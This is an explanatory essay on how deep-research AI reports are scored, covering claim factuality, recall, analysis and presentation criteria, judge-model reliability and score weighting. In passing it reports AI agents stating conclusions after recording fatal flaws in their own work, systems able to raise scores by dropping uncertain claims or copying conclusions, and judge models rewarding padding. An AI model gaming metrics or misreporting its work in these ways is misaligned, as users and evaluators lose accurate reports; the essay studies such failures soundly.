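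Claim Factuality excludes unsourced claims from its denominator. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, of which 60 have a traceable source, 20 need one but lack it, and 20 don't need one. If the cited pages support 45 of the 60, Claim Factuality is 45/60, or 75%, even if the system invented all 20 claims that lack a needed source. Another measure, Evidence Coverage, is the share of all claims that have a traceable source, here 60%. Claims that lack a needed source lower this score, but so do harmless summaries that don't need one.

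To test the final checking step, two people judged a small sample of 100 randomly chosen claims. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They found 82 claims supported and five unsupported, which leaves 13 without a usable verdict, probably because the pages did not open. The program's F1 for supported claims, measured against these judgments, was 87.25%.

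That figure is less impressive than it looks, because only five of the 87 claims were unsupported and approving all 87 would have given an F1 of about 97%. The program judged 77% of the claims correctly. In at least 15 of its roughly 20 mistakes, it must have rejected a claim that people considered supported. It seems to be too strict, so its scores may underestimate how faithfully reports use their sources. Because five unsupported claims were too few for a proper test, Han and colleagues created more by reversing the meaning of supported claims or changing their numbers. On this larger set, the program was right 88.5% of the time, which is better evidence that it can detect errors, at least fairly obvious ones.

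Even a perfect version of Claim Factuality would measure whether claims agree with the cited pages, not whether they are true. On Information Integrity, the group of measures that includes Claim Factuality, GPT-5.2 scored 5.57 out of 10 when it could search the web and 2.11 when it worked from memory. It scored lower without search because it had few usable sources to cite.

The two methods also differ greatly in cost. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces this to about $63, but accuracy drops to 76.3%. DEER's final checking step costs 95 cents per thousand claims, because the program reads only selected extracts from pages the report has already identified. By comparison, Li and colleagues spend about 25 cents marking a whole report against its criteria.

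### Why neither can replace recall

Both programs can check only the claims a report makes. Neither has a list of what the report should have included, so Report D in the table, with its ten true but irrelevant claims, would do well on either test. A system could also improve its result by deleting every claim it was unsure of, including the ones its reader most needed, but its recall would fall.

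Checking claims helps with some of the hard cases. DeepFact-Eval could accept the newer railway figure, or a correct statement that contradicts an error in the source article. It could also confirm a fact that the article omits, but it could not show whether the fact was important enough to require in a report.

Several recent tests therefore measure both. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) scores a report's coverage of task-specific criteria separately from the accuracy of its claims, and *LifeSearch* (2026) has separate criteria for information coverage and factual accuracy. Li and colleagues publish no precision score alongside recall, so their results would not distinguish report A from report B.

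## What analysis measures

An analysis criterion requires a report to draw a conclusion from its facts. Li and colleagues describe analysis as combining retrieved information into insights that "go beyond simple aggregation". They expect a report to identify trends, explain causes, make comparisons and reach conclusions that answer the question. The score is the share of these requirements that a report meets.

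An average task has about 13 analysis criteria, so each is worth nearly eight percentage points of the analysis score. A recall criterion is worth about two points of the recall score, so a badly chosen criterion distorts the analysis score much more. The analysis score also combines several skills. A low score from Li and colleagues could mean that a system missed trends, explained badly or never reached a verdict, whereas Sharma and colleagues mark "synthesis of information" and "implicit reasoning" as separate categories.

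### Facts and viewpoints

Li and colleagues tell the model that drafts the criteria to treat facts as recall and viewpoints as analysis. Their expert reviewers instead checked that each analysis criterion required reasoning rather than just looking something up. The two tests agree in easy cases, such as Peter van Mensch's year of birth, which is a fact that a system can look up, or an assessment of his influence, which is a viewpoint that it has to argue for. They conflict when somebody has already published the viewpoint, or when a system has to work out a fact for itself.

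A system may not use the source article, but it can often find another review of the same subject. Li and colleagues' list, for example, includes two reviews of T-cell exhaustion, the process by which immune cells lose their ability to fight a tumour or a long infection. If a system finds the expected conclusion in a different review and repeats it, the judge model still gives it the mark, because it is instructed to penalize only citations of the source article. Users may not mind, since an expert's conclusion is often more useful to them than the system's own, but a high analysis score doesn't prove that the system did the reasoning.

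Causal claims are hard to classify because a conclusion can later become an established finding. One of the source articles pools studies of salt substitutes to estimate their effect on heart disease and related conditions. The researchers had to infer that effect from the studies, but a system that finds the result in a later guideline can report it as a fact.

The two samples that Li and colleagues give their drafting model don't make clear whether causal claims belong under recall or analysis. In the van Mensch sample, one recall criterion requires a report to state that Zbyněk Stránský's theory influenced van Mensch's doctoral research. An analysis criterion requires it to explain that van Mensch chose the University of Zagreb under the influence of Stránský and Ivo Maroević. A good biography could contain either of these causal claims.

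The sample on memory circuits is more consistent. A report earns a recall mark for stating that a design is slower because of stacking (putting transistors in series). It must explain why stacking reduces speed to meet the analysis criterion. This suggests a workable rule that stating an established cause counts as recall, while explaining the mechanism counts as analysis. However, a system could find the mechanism in an engineering textbook.

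Arithmetic causes the opposite problem. Suppose one country has 9,000 km of urban railway and another has 6,000 km. Saying that the first has 50% more is a comparison, which counts as analysis under Li and colleagues' definition, and a system may have to calculate the figure because no source gives it. But the figure is also a fact, since everyone who does the sum gets the same answer. The drafting instructions accept "simple quantitative analysis" as part of a task but don't specify which part of the score a calculated figure belongs to. Recall seems the better place when the task names both quantities, because the system only has to find them and divide. If the system has to work out that length per resident is the fairer comparison, that choice is analysis. A report that lacks one of the two lengths will probably fail a criterion that checks the figure, whether it is scored as recall or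 analysis, so a failed search can lower the analysis score too.

The hardest case is a good conclusion that differs from the article's. Suppose a report on the small-cities question gives low pay as the cause, while the article gives a mismatch in job structure. The report compares wages for the same jobs in small and large cities, and cites a survey in which people who left gave pay as their main reason. Its argument may be as strong as the article's, and both causes may be at work, but the report fails the criterion.

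Li and colleagues partly anticipate this. Their instructions allow the drafting model to leave out an article's more subjective parts, because a system is unlikely to reproduce the same analysis. This makes the marking fairer, but the conclusions that remain are probably the ones closest to established facts, and people often commission research because the answer is a matter of judgement.

### Presence, agreement and validity

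An analysis score could mean that the required kind of analysis is present, that its conclusion agrees with the article's, or that its reasoning is valid. Reasoning is valid here if the evidence in the report supports the conclusion as firmly as the report claims. Four invented answers to the small-cities question show how these can come apart:

| Explanation in the report | Present | Agrees with article | Valid |
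|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs don't match local skills, shown by vacancies and graduates' subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs don't match local skills, "shown" by a falling population | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay is too low, shown by wage comparisons and a survey of leavers | Yes | No | Yes |
| None, only population figures | No | No | Nothing to assess |

A topic-level criterion passes the first three reports, while a content-bearing criterion passes only the first two. The content-bearing criterion therefore checks presence and agreement but not validity, because it passes the second report even though a falling population is consistent with almost any explanation.

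The judge model's instructions confirm this, since they don't require it to consider whether the rest of the report justifies the sentence it quotes. The expert reviewers considered logic when they reviewed the criteria, but they didn't review the reports. Their work makes a matching conclusion more likely to be true, but it doesn't show how a particular report reached that conclusion.

Some criteria come closer to testing an argument's validity because they include one of its steps, as the van Mensch criterion on museums' educational function does. If the criteria cover every important step, a report has to set out most of the argument to score well, but it could still assert each step without evidence.

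Other criteria name a connection or mechanism without describing it, so they don't check agreement. One in the van Mensch sample requires a report to explain "the relation between decentralization and the rise of community/ecomuseums", but does not state what the relation is. At least four of the sample's 19 analysis criteria are like this. The judge model has to rely on its own knowledge to grade them, as it does with topic-level criteria.

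The difference between agreement and good reasoning would matter less if the two usually went together. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes a small study in which language models predicted the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. The quality of a model's reasoning barely predicted whether its answer matched the court's decision. This is weak evidence, because the three people who scored the reasoning agreed with each other little more than they would by chance (0.09 to 0.14 on kappa and a similar measure), and such noisy scores could hide a real connection.

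*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers AI agents that run their own experiments on 100 research tasks. In 82.5% of the analyses, the agent reported its conclusion even after finding and writing down a fatal flaw in its work. The rate may be quite different for reports based on web searches, which involve no experiments. But if an unsupported conclusion like this happened to match the expected one, it would get full credit under a content-bearing criterion.

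### Two judge models and 989 financial reports

In their test, built from Chinese financial research, Wang and colleagues marked presence and validity separately on the same reports. Ten models working as research agents each attempted 99 tasks, and all but one run succeeded, leaving 989 reports. Two judge models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, marked them all.

For presence, the judge models decided whether each report contained the required analytical content, such as a comparison with named competitors. They agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 decisions (Cohen's kappa 0.71). In a sample of 30 reports, Wang and colleagues also deleted the passages that answered a particular question. On the 27 questions they could analyse, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with the DeepSeek judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the GPT judge. Adding irrelevant or repeated text did not detectably raise scores,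 although a sample this small could miss an effect of up to about three points out of 100.

To assess validity, the same judge models looked for violations of ten general rules, which covered problems such as uncheckable calculations, missing steps in an inference, overstated causes and neglected conflicts in the evidence. Across 9,196 pairings of a report with an analytical question, the median kappa for the ten rules was only 0.16. The highest was 0.29, for calculations. The DeepSeek judge flagged 11,956 violations and the GPT judge 6,719. On whether sources were qualified to support the claims, DeepSeek flagged 341 questions and GPT flagged 25, with only eight in common.

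Wang and colleagues offer several possible explanations, none of which they tested separately:

- The presence checks specify what counts as a pass, while the general rules leave the judge model to decide what "overstated" means.
- Answering yes or no about one item is a different job from searching a passage for any of ten kinds of flaw.
- Reports passed about half of the presence checks, but most rules flagged fewer than one question in six.
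- The DeepSeek judge used a lower reasoning setting for the rules than for the presence checks, although the GPT judge used a high setting for both.

Part of the gap is probably because violations are rare. The published counts for the source rule imply that the judge models gave the same verdict on 96% of questions, mostly because neither found a problem, yet kappa was 0.04. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when both judges almost never flag anything. The effect is similar for the presence checks that cancel credit for an inadequate substitute, such as an industry average in place of named competitors. These checks are rarely triggered, and the judge models agreed on 99% of them, but kappa was only 0.39.

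Rarity doesn't fully explain the low agreement. The judges flagged calculations on 33% and 13% of questions, so these flags were not rare, yet kappa was only 0.29. Vague thresholds seem a likely cause, but testing this would require rewriting the rules with explicit conditions and marking the same reports again.

The higher figure for presence doesn't prove that the marks are correct. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of systems that write literature reviews, two judge models agreed more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they matched experts poorly. They seemed to share a preference for polished writing. Low agreement is easier to interpret, since opposite verdicts on the same passage can't both be right. Wang and colleagues sensibly leave the rule violations out of their scores.

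### ReportLogic

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, set out to measure logical quality directly. They ask whether a reader can trace, understand and verify a report's argument, a property they call auditability, and divide it into eight qualities at three levels:

| Level | What a good report does |
|---|---|
| Whole report | Takes a clear position on the question; gives every section a role in the argument; avoids contradictions |
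| Flow | Introduces ideas before using them; connects each statement to the next |
| Argument | Gives enough relevant evidence; explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion; states limits and alternatives |

The argument level draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the link between evidence and conclusion a warrant. Zhao and colleagues illustrate a missing warrant with a report on the market for cell lysis devices, which break open cells in laboratories. The report claims that growth in the biomedical industry has increased demand for the devices, but it doesn't explain which laboratory work is growing, why breaking open cells slows that work, or why laboratories would respond by buying more equipment. A reader therefore can't check the reasoning, though the claim may well be true.

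A report's figures can also contradict each other. One report on household income in China puts 1%, 10% and 45% of households in three social strata and about 25% in the bottom four. It also puts 80 million households in another stratum, which is 25% of the total implied by its other figures. These shares add up to 106%, even without the richest stratum. A criterion that checks one figure at a time could pass several of them without exposing the contradiction.

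To build the test, Zhao and colleagues took questions from earlier deep-research tests and from two question-and-answer sites, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. A search program retrieved web passages, and four general-purpose language models wrote reports from them, so the reports may differ from those of full deep-research systems. Another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then wrote guidance for comparing each pair of reports. For each of the eight qualities, it gave a question to ask, passages to inspect, and examples of good and bad treatment. Three trained annotators labelled 1,572 pairs, choosing the better report or declaring a tie, and the majority decided each label.

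The annotators agreed much more when they had guidance. On 200 pairs, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.37 without criteria, 0.67 with general definitions of the eight qualities and 0.71 with the tailored guidance. This means people can judge reasoning fairly consistently when they compare two reports and know what to look for. Most of the improvement came from the general definitions, which suggests that general rules need not produce agreement as low as Wang and colleagues found, although choosing the better of two reports is a different task from finding flaws in one.

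Some of the extra agreement from tailored guidance may also come from annotators adopting the same model's criteria for what matters, although they checked that the guidance was usable and could have it rewritten. Agreement was lowest on contradictions, at 0.42, perhaps because the conflicting statements can be pages apart.

Since human comparisons are expensive, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge model called LogicJudge. They had three stronger models compare pairs of reports, and kept only the pairs where all three chose the same report regardless of which came first. They then tested LogicJudge and 16 other models against the human labels, and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the label in both orders. LogicJudge was right on 74.5% of pairs from the deep-research tests, 75.0% from Zhihu and 73.0% from Quora.

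These were the best results on all three sets, but by small margins. On the deep-research set, Qwen3-Max scored 73.5%, a difference of only one pair out of 102, and those pairs come from just 17 questions. Even the best judge model disagreed with the human majority, or changed its answer when the order changed, on about a quarter of pairs.

Zhao and colleagues also altered 300 reports to see what misled the judge models. In some, they planted one specific defect, such as a missing warrant, and a judge model failed if it didn't prefer the original. OpenAI's o3, a model trained for extended reasoning, was relatively likely to fail when warrants were missing or connections between sentences were broken. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models fill in the missing step and so fail to detect the gap. In other reports, they changed the surface but not the logic. Padding the text with repetition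 was the most effective way to make a judge model prefer the altered report, and LogicJudge was also susceptible to it.

ReportLogic does not measure whether a report's facts are true, so a report that argues carefully from false figures could do well. ReportLogic also has no expected conclusion, so it would treat the pay and job-mismatch explanations equally if both were well argued. This makes it fairer to original conclusions than a content-bearing criterion, but also means it cannot detect a well-argued mistake.

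### Checking reasoning against outside evidence

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) is meant to cover both a report's logic and the facts behind it. An AI agent with search tools writes challenging questions about the task and a plan for checking the answers. A second agent extracts the relevant reasoning from the report, looks for outside evidence and, starting from a score of ten, deducts points for gaps in logic, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.

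Ben Avraham and colleagues produced two reports on each of ten questions, one sound and one with planted flaws such as circular arguments. The flawed reports were just as fluent, but their reasoning scores were about 40% lower on average. Under RACE, their scores were about 9% lower on average, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a RACE score is relative to a reference report. If a report initially matches the reference, a 9% fall in its RACE score means its own total fell by about 17%. That is still well below 40%, and the relative scoring doesn't account for flawed reports sometimes scoring higher. The test favours DREAM in one respect, because DREAM's reasoning score targets the kind of flaw that the researchers planted, while RACE also covers other qualities. The test also used only ten questions and deliberate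 errors, so we don't yet know how well the method finds the subtler mistakes that systems make on their own.

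## What presentation measures

Li and colleagues define presentation as how well a system organizes and communicates its findings "in a clear, user-accessible, and verifiable way". Tasks have an average of 5.7 presentation criteria, so failing one lowers a report's presentation score by about 18 points but its total score by only 1.4.

### Five components

The definition covers obeying the format that the task asked for, organisation, readability, the use of tables and figures, and references that a reader can check. Each component has some aspects that a yes-or-no criterion can settle and others that are a matter of degree:

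| Component | Yes or no | Matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Requested format | Does the report have the four parts that the task named? | Does it read like a formal academic report? |
| Organisation | Are the works in chronological order? | Does each section build on the one before? |
| Readability | Does the report define each abbreviation at first use? | Is the prose easy to follow? |
| Tables and figures | Does the table have the required columns? | Does the table make the comparison clearer? |
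| References | Does every statistic have a link to a source? | How easily can a reader find the supporting passage? |

Yes-or-no criteria work best for checking whether a report follows the requested format, because the task sets the standard. They can also check whether references are present, but not whether the linked pages support the claims, which FACT measures. Li and colleagues include references in their definition of presentation, but none of the seven presentation criteria in their two samples requires them.

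Readability is the hardest component to score as yes or no. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), which covers deep research for businesses, instead rates structure, fluency, complexity of language, cohesion and formatting on five-point scales and averages the scores.

But when *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) had judge models give each report a single rating on a scale such as 0 to 10, the ratings agreed with human judgments less than 60% of the time. Once a model had judged a report good overall, it rarely checked it for faults. The benchmark therefore marks presentation against a checklist of ten common errors, covering structure, grammar, citations, duplication and formatting.

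*Beyond Single-shot Writing* also uses ten yes-or-no questions, the same ones for every report. Some of the answers are still matters of degree. One question is whether the writing is "clear and professional at the sentence level", which includes consistent tenses, few colloquialisms and no exaggeration, so the judge model has to decide how many lapses are too many.

### Criteria that mix facts and format

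Li and colleagues' sample task on memory circuits asks for a survey of circuit designs and a table comparing thirteen of them. One recall criterion lists the five columns the table must have. This is a format requirement, and a presentation criterion repeats it, so a report with the wrong columns loses a mark in both recall and presentation.

That presentation criterion also requires all thirteen rows, and another requires the survey to cover eleven of the designs. Suppose a report is perfect except that it omits SAOC, one of these eleven, because the system never found it. The report loses four of the 47 recall marks, for the design's name, mechanism, main cost and table row, so its recall falls to 91%. It also fails two of the four presentation criteria, so its presentation score falls to 50%. A reader of these scores would think the report was well researched but badly set out, when its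 only fault was a gap in the research.

In the van Mensch sample, the criterion on chronological order has a similar problem because it also requires the report to include every work named in the criteria. An ordered list with one title missing gets the same mark as a jumbled one. The system being tested is never given the criteria. The judge model may not receive all the titles either, because Li and colleagues submit the criteria in batches of 50 and this sample has 89. The criterion also violates their drafting instructions, which require each criterion to be usable by itself.

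The reviewers probably removed most of the presentation criteria that depended on finding every fact. Several systems score 90% on presentation with recall below 40%, which they could hardly do if many such criteria remained in the finished test.

### Why scores bunch near the top

In Li and colleagues' first results, eight systems scored between 75% and 92% on presentation, and four of them were between 89% and 92%.

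The main reason is probably that the task specifies the format, whereas the system has to find the required facts and conclusions itself. Deep-research systems are good at following explicit format instructions. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a program simulating a user asked for changes to a finished report, such as adding a summary or using bullet points. Five systems made the requested format change between 86% and 99% of the time. Yes-or-no marking also raises scores, because a confusing table meets a criterion that requires a table just as well as a clear one does.

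Systems' scores differ more on other tests. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives newer results for four systems, which scored between 81% and 87% on Li and colleagues' presentation criteria. The same systems scored between 53% and 64% on the communication criteria in ResearchRubrics, and between 21% and 75% on an in-house measure of organisation and clarity. Gemini's system scored 21% on the in-house measure but 85% on Li and colleagues' criteria. The in-house test is the developers' own, so its scores are weak evidence about the quality of a rival's reports. Still, the wider spread suggests that scores on Li and colleagues' test are close together partly because of its criteria, and not only because the systems are equally good.

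Tests of presentation can also rank the same systems differently. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research has the highest presentation score of the 17 systems on Wang, Ming and colleagues' leaderboard, where scores range from 52% to 84%. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, it comes last of five, with about 90%, while the others score between 96% and almost 100%. It lost points mainly because it consistently failed one of the ten questions, on whether a report uses lists or tables where they suit the content. The two tests used different tasks and judge models, but they also seem to reward different qualities.

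Presentation scores can identify a weak system even when scores are near the maximum. The best system in Li and colleagues' first results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, failed about 8% of the presentation criteria, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max failed about 25%, roughly three times as many. Among the top four systems, however, the largest gap is less than three percentage points, or about 20 of the test's roughly 746 presentation criteria, which is too small to rank them with any confidence.

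Such a test can also detect when a system's reports get worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, OpenAI's system revised its reports to add one missing point, and its presentation scores fell by about five points on all three sets of questions, from starting scores of 96% to 98%. A user could take this as a reason to recheck revised reports. But a score of 90% doesn't show that a report is well written, because few of the criteria test the quality of the writing.

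### LongJudgeBench

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used human ratings of presentation to test judge models. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes 640 reports collected as Word documents to preserve the tables, figures and layout. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Mita each answered four versions of 40 tasks. Some versions gave clear instructions, while others were vague or tried to provoke a biased report.

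Two annotators with relevant backgrounds scored each report from 0 to 10 on three qualities:

- logical structure, which covers the overall organisation, the division into sections, the match between headings and content, and the coherence of the reasoning;
- presentation form, which covers fluency, conciseness, readability, and how well the text and visual elements work together;
- bias checking, which covers fairness, logical fallacies, one-sidedness, excessive reliance on authority, and misleading statements.

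These definitions divide the subject differently than Li and colleagues do. Coherent reasoning counts as part of structure here, although it has more to do with analysis, and neither structure nor presentation form includes references.

A third annotator helped settle large disagreements. The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency between raters on which 1 is perfect, was 0.76 for the average of two people's scores. It would be about 0.61 for one person's scores, so individual raters still differed noticeably.

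Chen and colleagues then tested eight judge-model setups, each with four kinds of guidance. They took pairs of reports on the same task and checked whether the judge model preferred the same report as the annotators. On average, the two agreed on only 45% of pairs. The best result was 57%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with written criteria. Criteria raised the average from 42% to 48%.

The judge models ranked the reports slightly better than chance, even though their average was below 50%. The average could fall that low because a verdict counted as wrong if a judge model scored two reports equally and the annotators did not. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from -1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), was between 0.14 and 0.29 for every combination of model and guidance.

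These results use a weighted total of all three qualities, so they don't show how well any model judges presentation form by itself. A judge model's agreement could have dropped because of bias rather than presentation.

Structure was tested separately, on a different set of documents. Two experts ranked four literature surveys on each of 41 computer science topics by how well they were organized. Judge models matched the experts' preferences on 15% to 82% of pairs. The guidance a model received made a large difference. Qwen3-Max matched 82% when it had reference material, but only 50% when it had criteria as well. A judge model could also get many pairs right just by preferring the longer survey. One survey in each group came from a basic system and averaged about 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words), while the other three averaged at least 23,000.

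Good structure can also lead a judge model to overrate the rest of a report. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report contained about 12,000 tokens of well-organized background but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10 overall, while the human score was 5.87.

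### The reader's background

Li and colleagues' definition of presentation also includes explaining the material at a level that suits the likely reader. They acknowledge that their criteria do not fully cover this and mainly assess formatting and layout.

Such a criterion is hard to write because the same passage can suit one reader and not another. Explaining what a transistor does would help a student reading about memory circuits but waste a chip designer's time. The tasks are supposed to sound as if a non-expert wrote them, so the reader presumably needs technical terms explained, but no presentation criterion in either sample requires this.

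Wang, Ming and colleagues name the audience in the task where appropriate. One task asks for a history of artistic styles, written as a formal academic report for undergraduates. They criticize the earlier DeepResearch Bench for often omitting the audience, which lets systems interpret the same question in different ways. Naming the audience makes the task clearer, but the marking also has to take the audience into account. Their presentation checklist concentrates on general errors, so a system could probably do well on it without writing for undergraduates.

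Li and colleagues doubt that a sentence or two about the audience is enough, because an undergraduate may already know many of the concepts and an experienced professor may still need some background. They expect a real solution to require systems that remember their users and learn over time what each one knows.

Later tests give systems more information about the reader. *Towards Personalized Deep Research* (2026) combines 50 tasks with 25 profiles of real users to make 250 queries. *Personalized Deep Research* (2026) uses people's own drafts, notes and papers, which contain far more evidence of what someone knows than the word "undergraduate" does. It uses reports those people wrote as the standard. However, a report shows how its writer explains a subject to others, which may not be how the writer needs it explained.

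## Whether the three parts should be scored separately

Graders scored content and writing separately long before deep-research systems existed. In 2001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began a series of contests for programs that summarize news articles, called the Document Understanding Conferences and, from 2008, the Text Analysis Conference. Assessors graded a summary's content apart from its linguistic quality, which covered problems such as bad grammar, repetition and unclear pronouns. Many early programs built summaries by copying sentences from the articles, so a summary could contain the right facts and still be hard to follow.

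Li and colleagues also split the content, into recall and analysis. They justify this only briefly, on the grounds that the three parts correspond to the core capabilities of a deep-research system. A fuller argument would rest on four premises:

1. A report can do well on one part and badly on another.
2. Failures on different parts have different causes and need different remedies.
3. A single total hides these differences.
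4. A judge model can mark each part without the result depending on the others.

If all four are true, a developer can use the part scores to decide what to fix, and a customer can use them to choose a system. The evidence supports separating presentation from the other two parts much better than it supports separating recall from analysis.

### The first scores

Li and colleagues tested eight systems available in November 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge model. The first four columns of scores are theirs, in percent. The last is the plain average of the three parts.

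| System | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Total | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 39.98 | 49.85 | 89.16 | 45.40 | 59.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.09 | 48.94 | 91.85 | 44.60 | 59.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.91 | 51.91 | 90.24 | 41.98 | 59.02 |
| Doubao | 34.83 | 49.43 | 83.51 | 40.99 | 55.92 |
| Qwen3-Max | 34.18 | 48.04 | 74.59 | 39.25 | 52.27 |
| Grok | 33.52 | 42.50 | 91.42 | 39.23 | 55.81 |
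| Perplexity | 33.05 | 44.47 | 79.34 | 38.58 | 52.29 |
| Tongyi | 22.95 | 35.89 | 86.13 | 29.89 | 48.32 |

Their discussion of these results partly contradicts the table. They describe Grok as "clearly leading" on presentation, although Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher. They also name Tongyi and Perplexity as the weaker systems on presentation, but Qwen3-Max scored lowest and Doubao scored lower than Tongyi.

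Grok's system ranked second of eight on presentation, but sixth on recall and seventh on analysis. Qwen3-Max had the opposite profile, ranking fifth on both recall and analysis and last on presentation. These ranks are better evidence than the gap between Grok's raw scores (91% of the presentation criteria met, but only 34% of the recall criteria), which means little by itself because every system scored far higher on presentation than on recall.

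Recall and analysis scores diverge less. In the clearest case, Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Gemini 3 Pro by four points on recall but led it by three on analysis. That lead is about 50 of the test's 1,686 analysis criteria, so a different set of tasks might reverse it.

Factuality and reasoning scores diverge more clearly in DREAM, the test by Ben Avraham and colleagues. Of the three open-source systems they compared, Tongyi scored 55.09 on factuality and 45.48 on reasoning, while LangChain's Open Deep Research had the lowest factuality score, 44.64, but scored 57.28 on reasoning. Factuality in DREAM measures whether a report's claims are true, so these results are only indirect evidence about recall.

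### Analysis depends on what the system found

A failed search can lower both the recall and analysis scores, as with the missing railway length. A developer who takes the low analysis score as a sign of poor reasoning will work on the wrong problem.

The published scores are consistent with this worry. *DuMate-DeepResearch* (2026), a technical report from Baidu on a newer system, lists scores on each part for 13 systems, including the eight above. Across the 13, the correlation is 0.98 between recall and analysis and 0.54 between recall and presentation, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. A system's recall score therefore predicts its analysis score quite well, but not its presentation score.

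The high correlation is partly due to the large differences between the best and worst systems. Tongyi is far behind the rest of the original eight, and among the other seven the correlation between recall and analysis is only 0.52. Seven systems are too few for a precise figure, but the analysis score seems to add information when a customer is choosing between close rivals. A high correlation also doesn't prove that poor searching causes poor analysis, because switching to a better language model will probably improve both.

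If analysis depended strictly on recall, the analysis scores would be much lower. Suppose every required conclusion needed two of the required facts, and a system found 40% of the facts at random. It would have both facts for only 16% of the conclusions (0.4 × 0.4). OpenAI's o3 system recalled 40% of the facts but met 50% of the analysis criteria, and all 13 systems scored higher on analysis than on recall. Perhaps the facts that matter most to a conclusion are the easiest to find. A system may also use facts that are not on the list, copy the conclusion from another review, or assert it without support.

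An evaluator could separate the two causes by scoring analysis only on conclusions whose supporting facts appear in the report. This would require linking each analysis criterion to the recall criteria it depends on, but Li and colleagues list the two separately in their samples. An evaluator could also make the search more similar for every model. *DRBench Pro* includes a comparison in which different language models use the same saved collection of web pages, search tools, research steps and budget. A model can still do better by writing better queries, but it can't benefit from a better search engine.

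There is little direct evidence on remedies, because developers who test changes to their systems tend to publish only the totals. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, from the Chinese company Meituan, gives totals for the full system and simplified versions of it on a subset of Li and colleagues' tasks. The full system scored 48.68. The total fell to 44.65 with simpler planning, and to 45.64 when one agent researched the whole report instead of several working on separate sections. Without the editing stage, the total was 48.60.

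The editing may still have been useful, because it mostly affects presentation, which makes up only about 8% of the total. If removing the editor had lowered the presentation score by five points, the total would have dropped by only 0.4. In another of Meituan's tests, reports were rated slightly more readable in an automatic comparison after two rounds of improved editing, while the total went from 55.87 to 55.68. A third round raised it to 58.38. These are small samples with one grade per report, so changes of a few tenths mean very little. With separate scores, the developers could at least have seen whether the editor was improving presentation or damaging recall.

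### What the total hides

In the first results, Qwen3-Max and Grok have almost the same total score (39.25 and 39.23), but Qwen3-Max scores 5.5 points higher on analysis and Grok scores 17 points higher on presentation. A customer who needs conclusions should probably prefer Qwen3-Max, but couldn't tell that from the totals.

The total depends mostly on recall, which makes up about 74% of the criteria in an average task. Analysis makes up 18% and presentation 8%. For OpenAI's o3 system, these weights give

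0.74 × 39.98 + 0.18 × 49.85 + 0.08 × 89.16 ≈ 45.7,

close to the published 45.40. The small difference arises because the proportions vary from task to task. One point of recall affects the total as much as nine points of presentation.

These weights reflect how many separate facts an article contains, and nobody chose them to measure what readers value. Giving the three parts equal weight moves Gemini 3 Pro into first place with 59.96, ahead of o3 with 59.66. Grok rises from sixth to fifth, and Qwen3-Max drops from fifth to seventh.

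The change in first place depends almost entirely on presentation. The o3 system leads Gemini 3 Pro by 0.9 points on both recall and analysis but trails it by 2.7 on presentation, so Gemini 3 Pro scores higher overall when presentation counts for more than about a quarter of the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the best analysis score, would rank first only if recall counted for less than 29%, even if presentation counted for nothing. Those weights might suit a reader who already has the data and wants help interpreting it.

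Weighting the three parts equally is no more neutral than weighting every criterion equally. Tasks average only 5.7 presentation criteria, so each would be worth nearly 6% of the total, and a missing subheading could lower the score as much as nine missing required facts. It makes more sense to publish the three scores separately and let readers weight them according to their needs.

A total also hides differences unrelated to the three parts. Li and colleagues break down the totals of seven systems by subject, and the average ranges from 28% on sports and fitness to 51% on software. Qwen3-Max scored 72% on fashion and beauty, where the other six averaged 28%, but that category has only two tasks. After adjusting for task difficulty, Li and colleagues found no system whose performance varied significantly by subject. Only Grok had a marginally significant difference between languages, scoring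 41.6% on the Chinese tasks and 36.8% on the English ones.

### The effect of moving a criterion

The marking program sorts the marks into the three parts only after the judge model has given them, so whether a report passes a criterion needn't depend on which part the criterion belongs to. The part scores do depend on how criteria are assigned, and some of the assignments in the two published samples are arbitrary.

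Suppose a report meets 21 of 53 recall criteria, six of 13 analysis criteria and five of six presentation criteria. Its recall score is 39.6% and its presentation score is 83.3%. If the reviewers then move one of the failed criteria, a rule about table columns, from recall to presentation, the recall score rises to 40.4% and the presentation score drops to 71.4% (five of seven). The report hasn't changed, and its total is still 32 of 72, or 44.4%.

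Part scores depend on how reviewers classify each criterion, but the total doesn't, which is a good reason to report the total alongside them. Classification matters less when comparing systems on the same tasks, because every report is scored on the same criteria, classified the same way. It matters more when someone reads a part score on its own. For example, a presentation score of 89% depends partly on which requirements the reviewers classified as presentation.

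### Newer scores and a new judge

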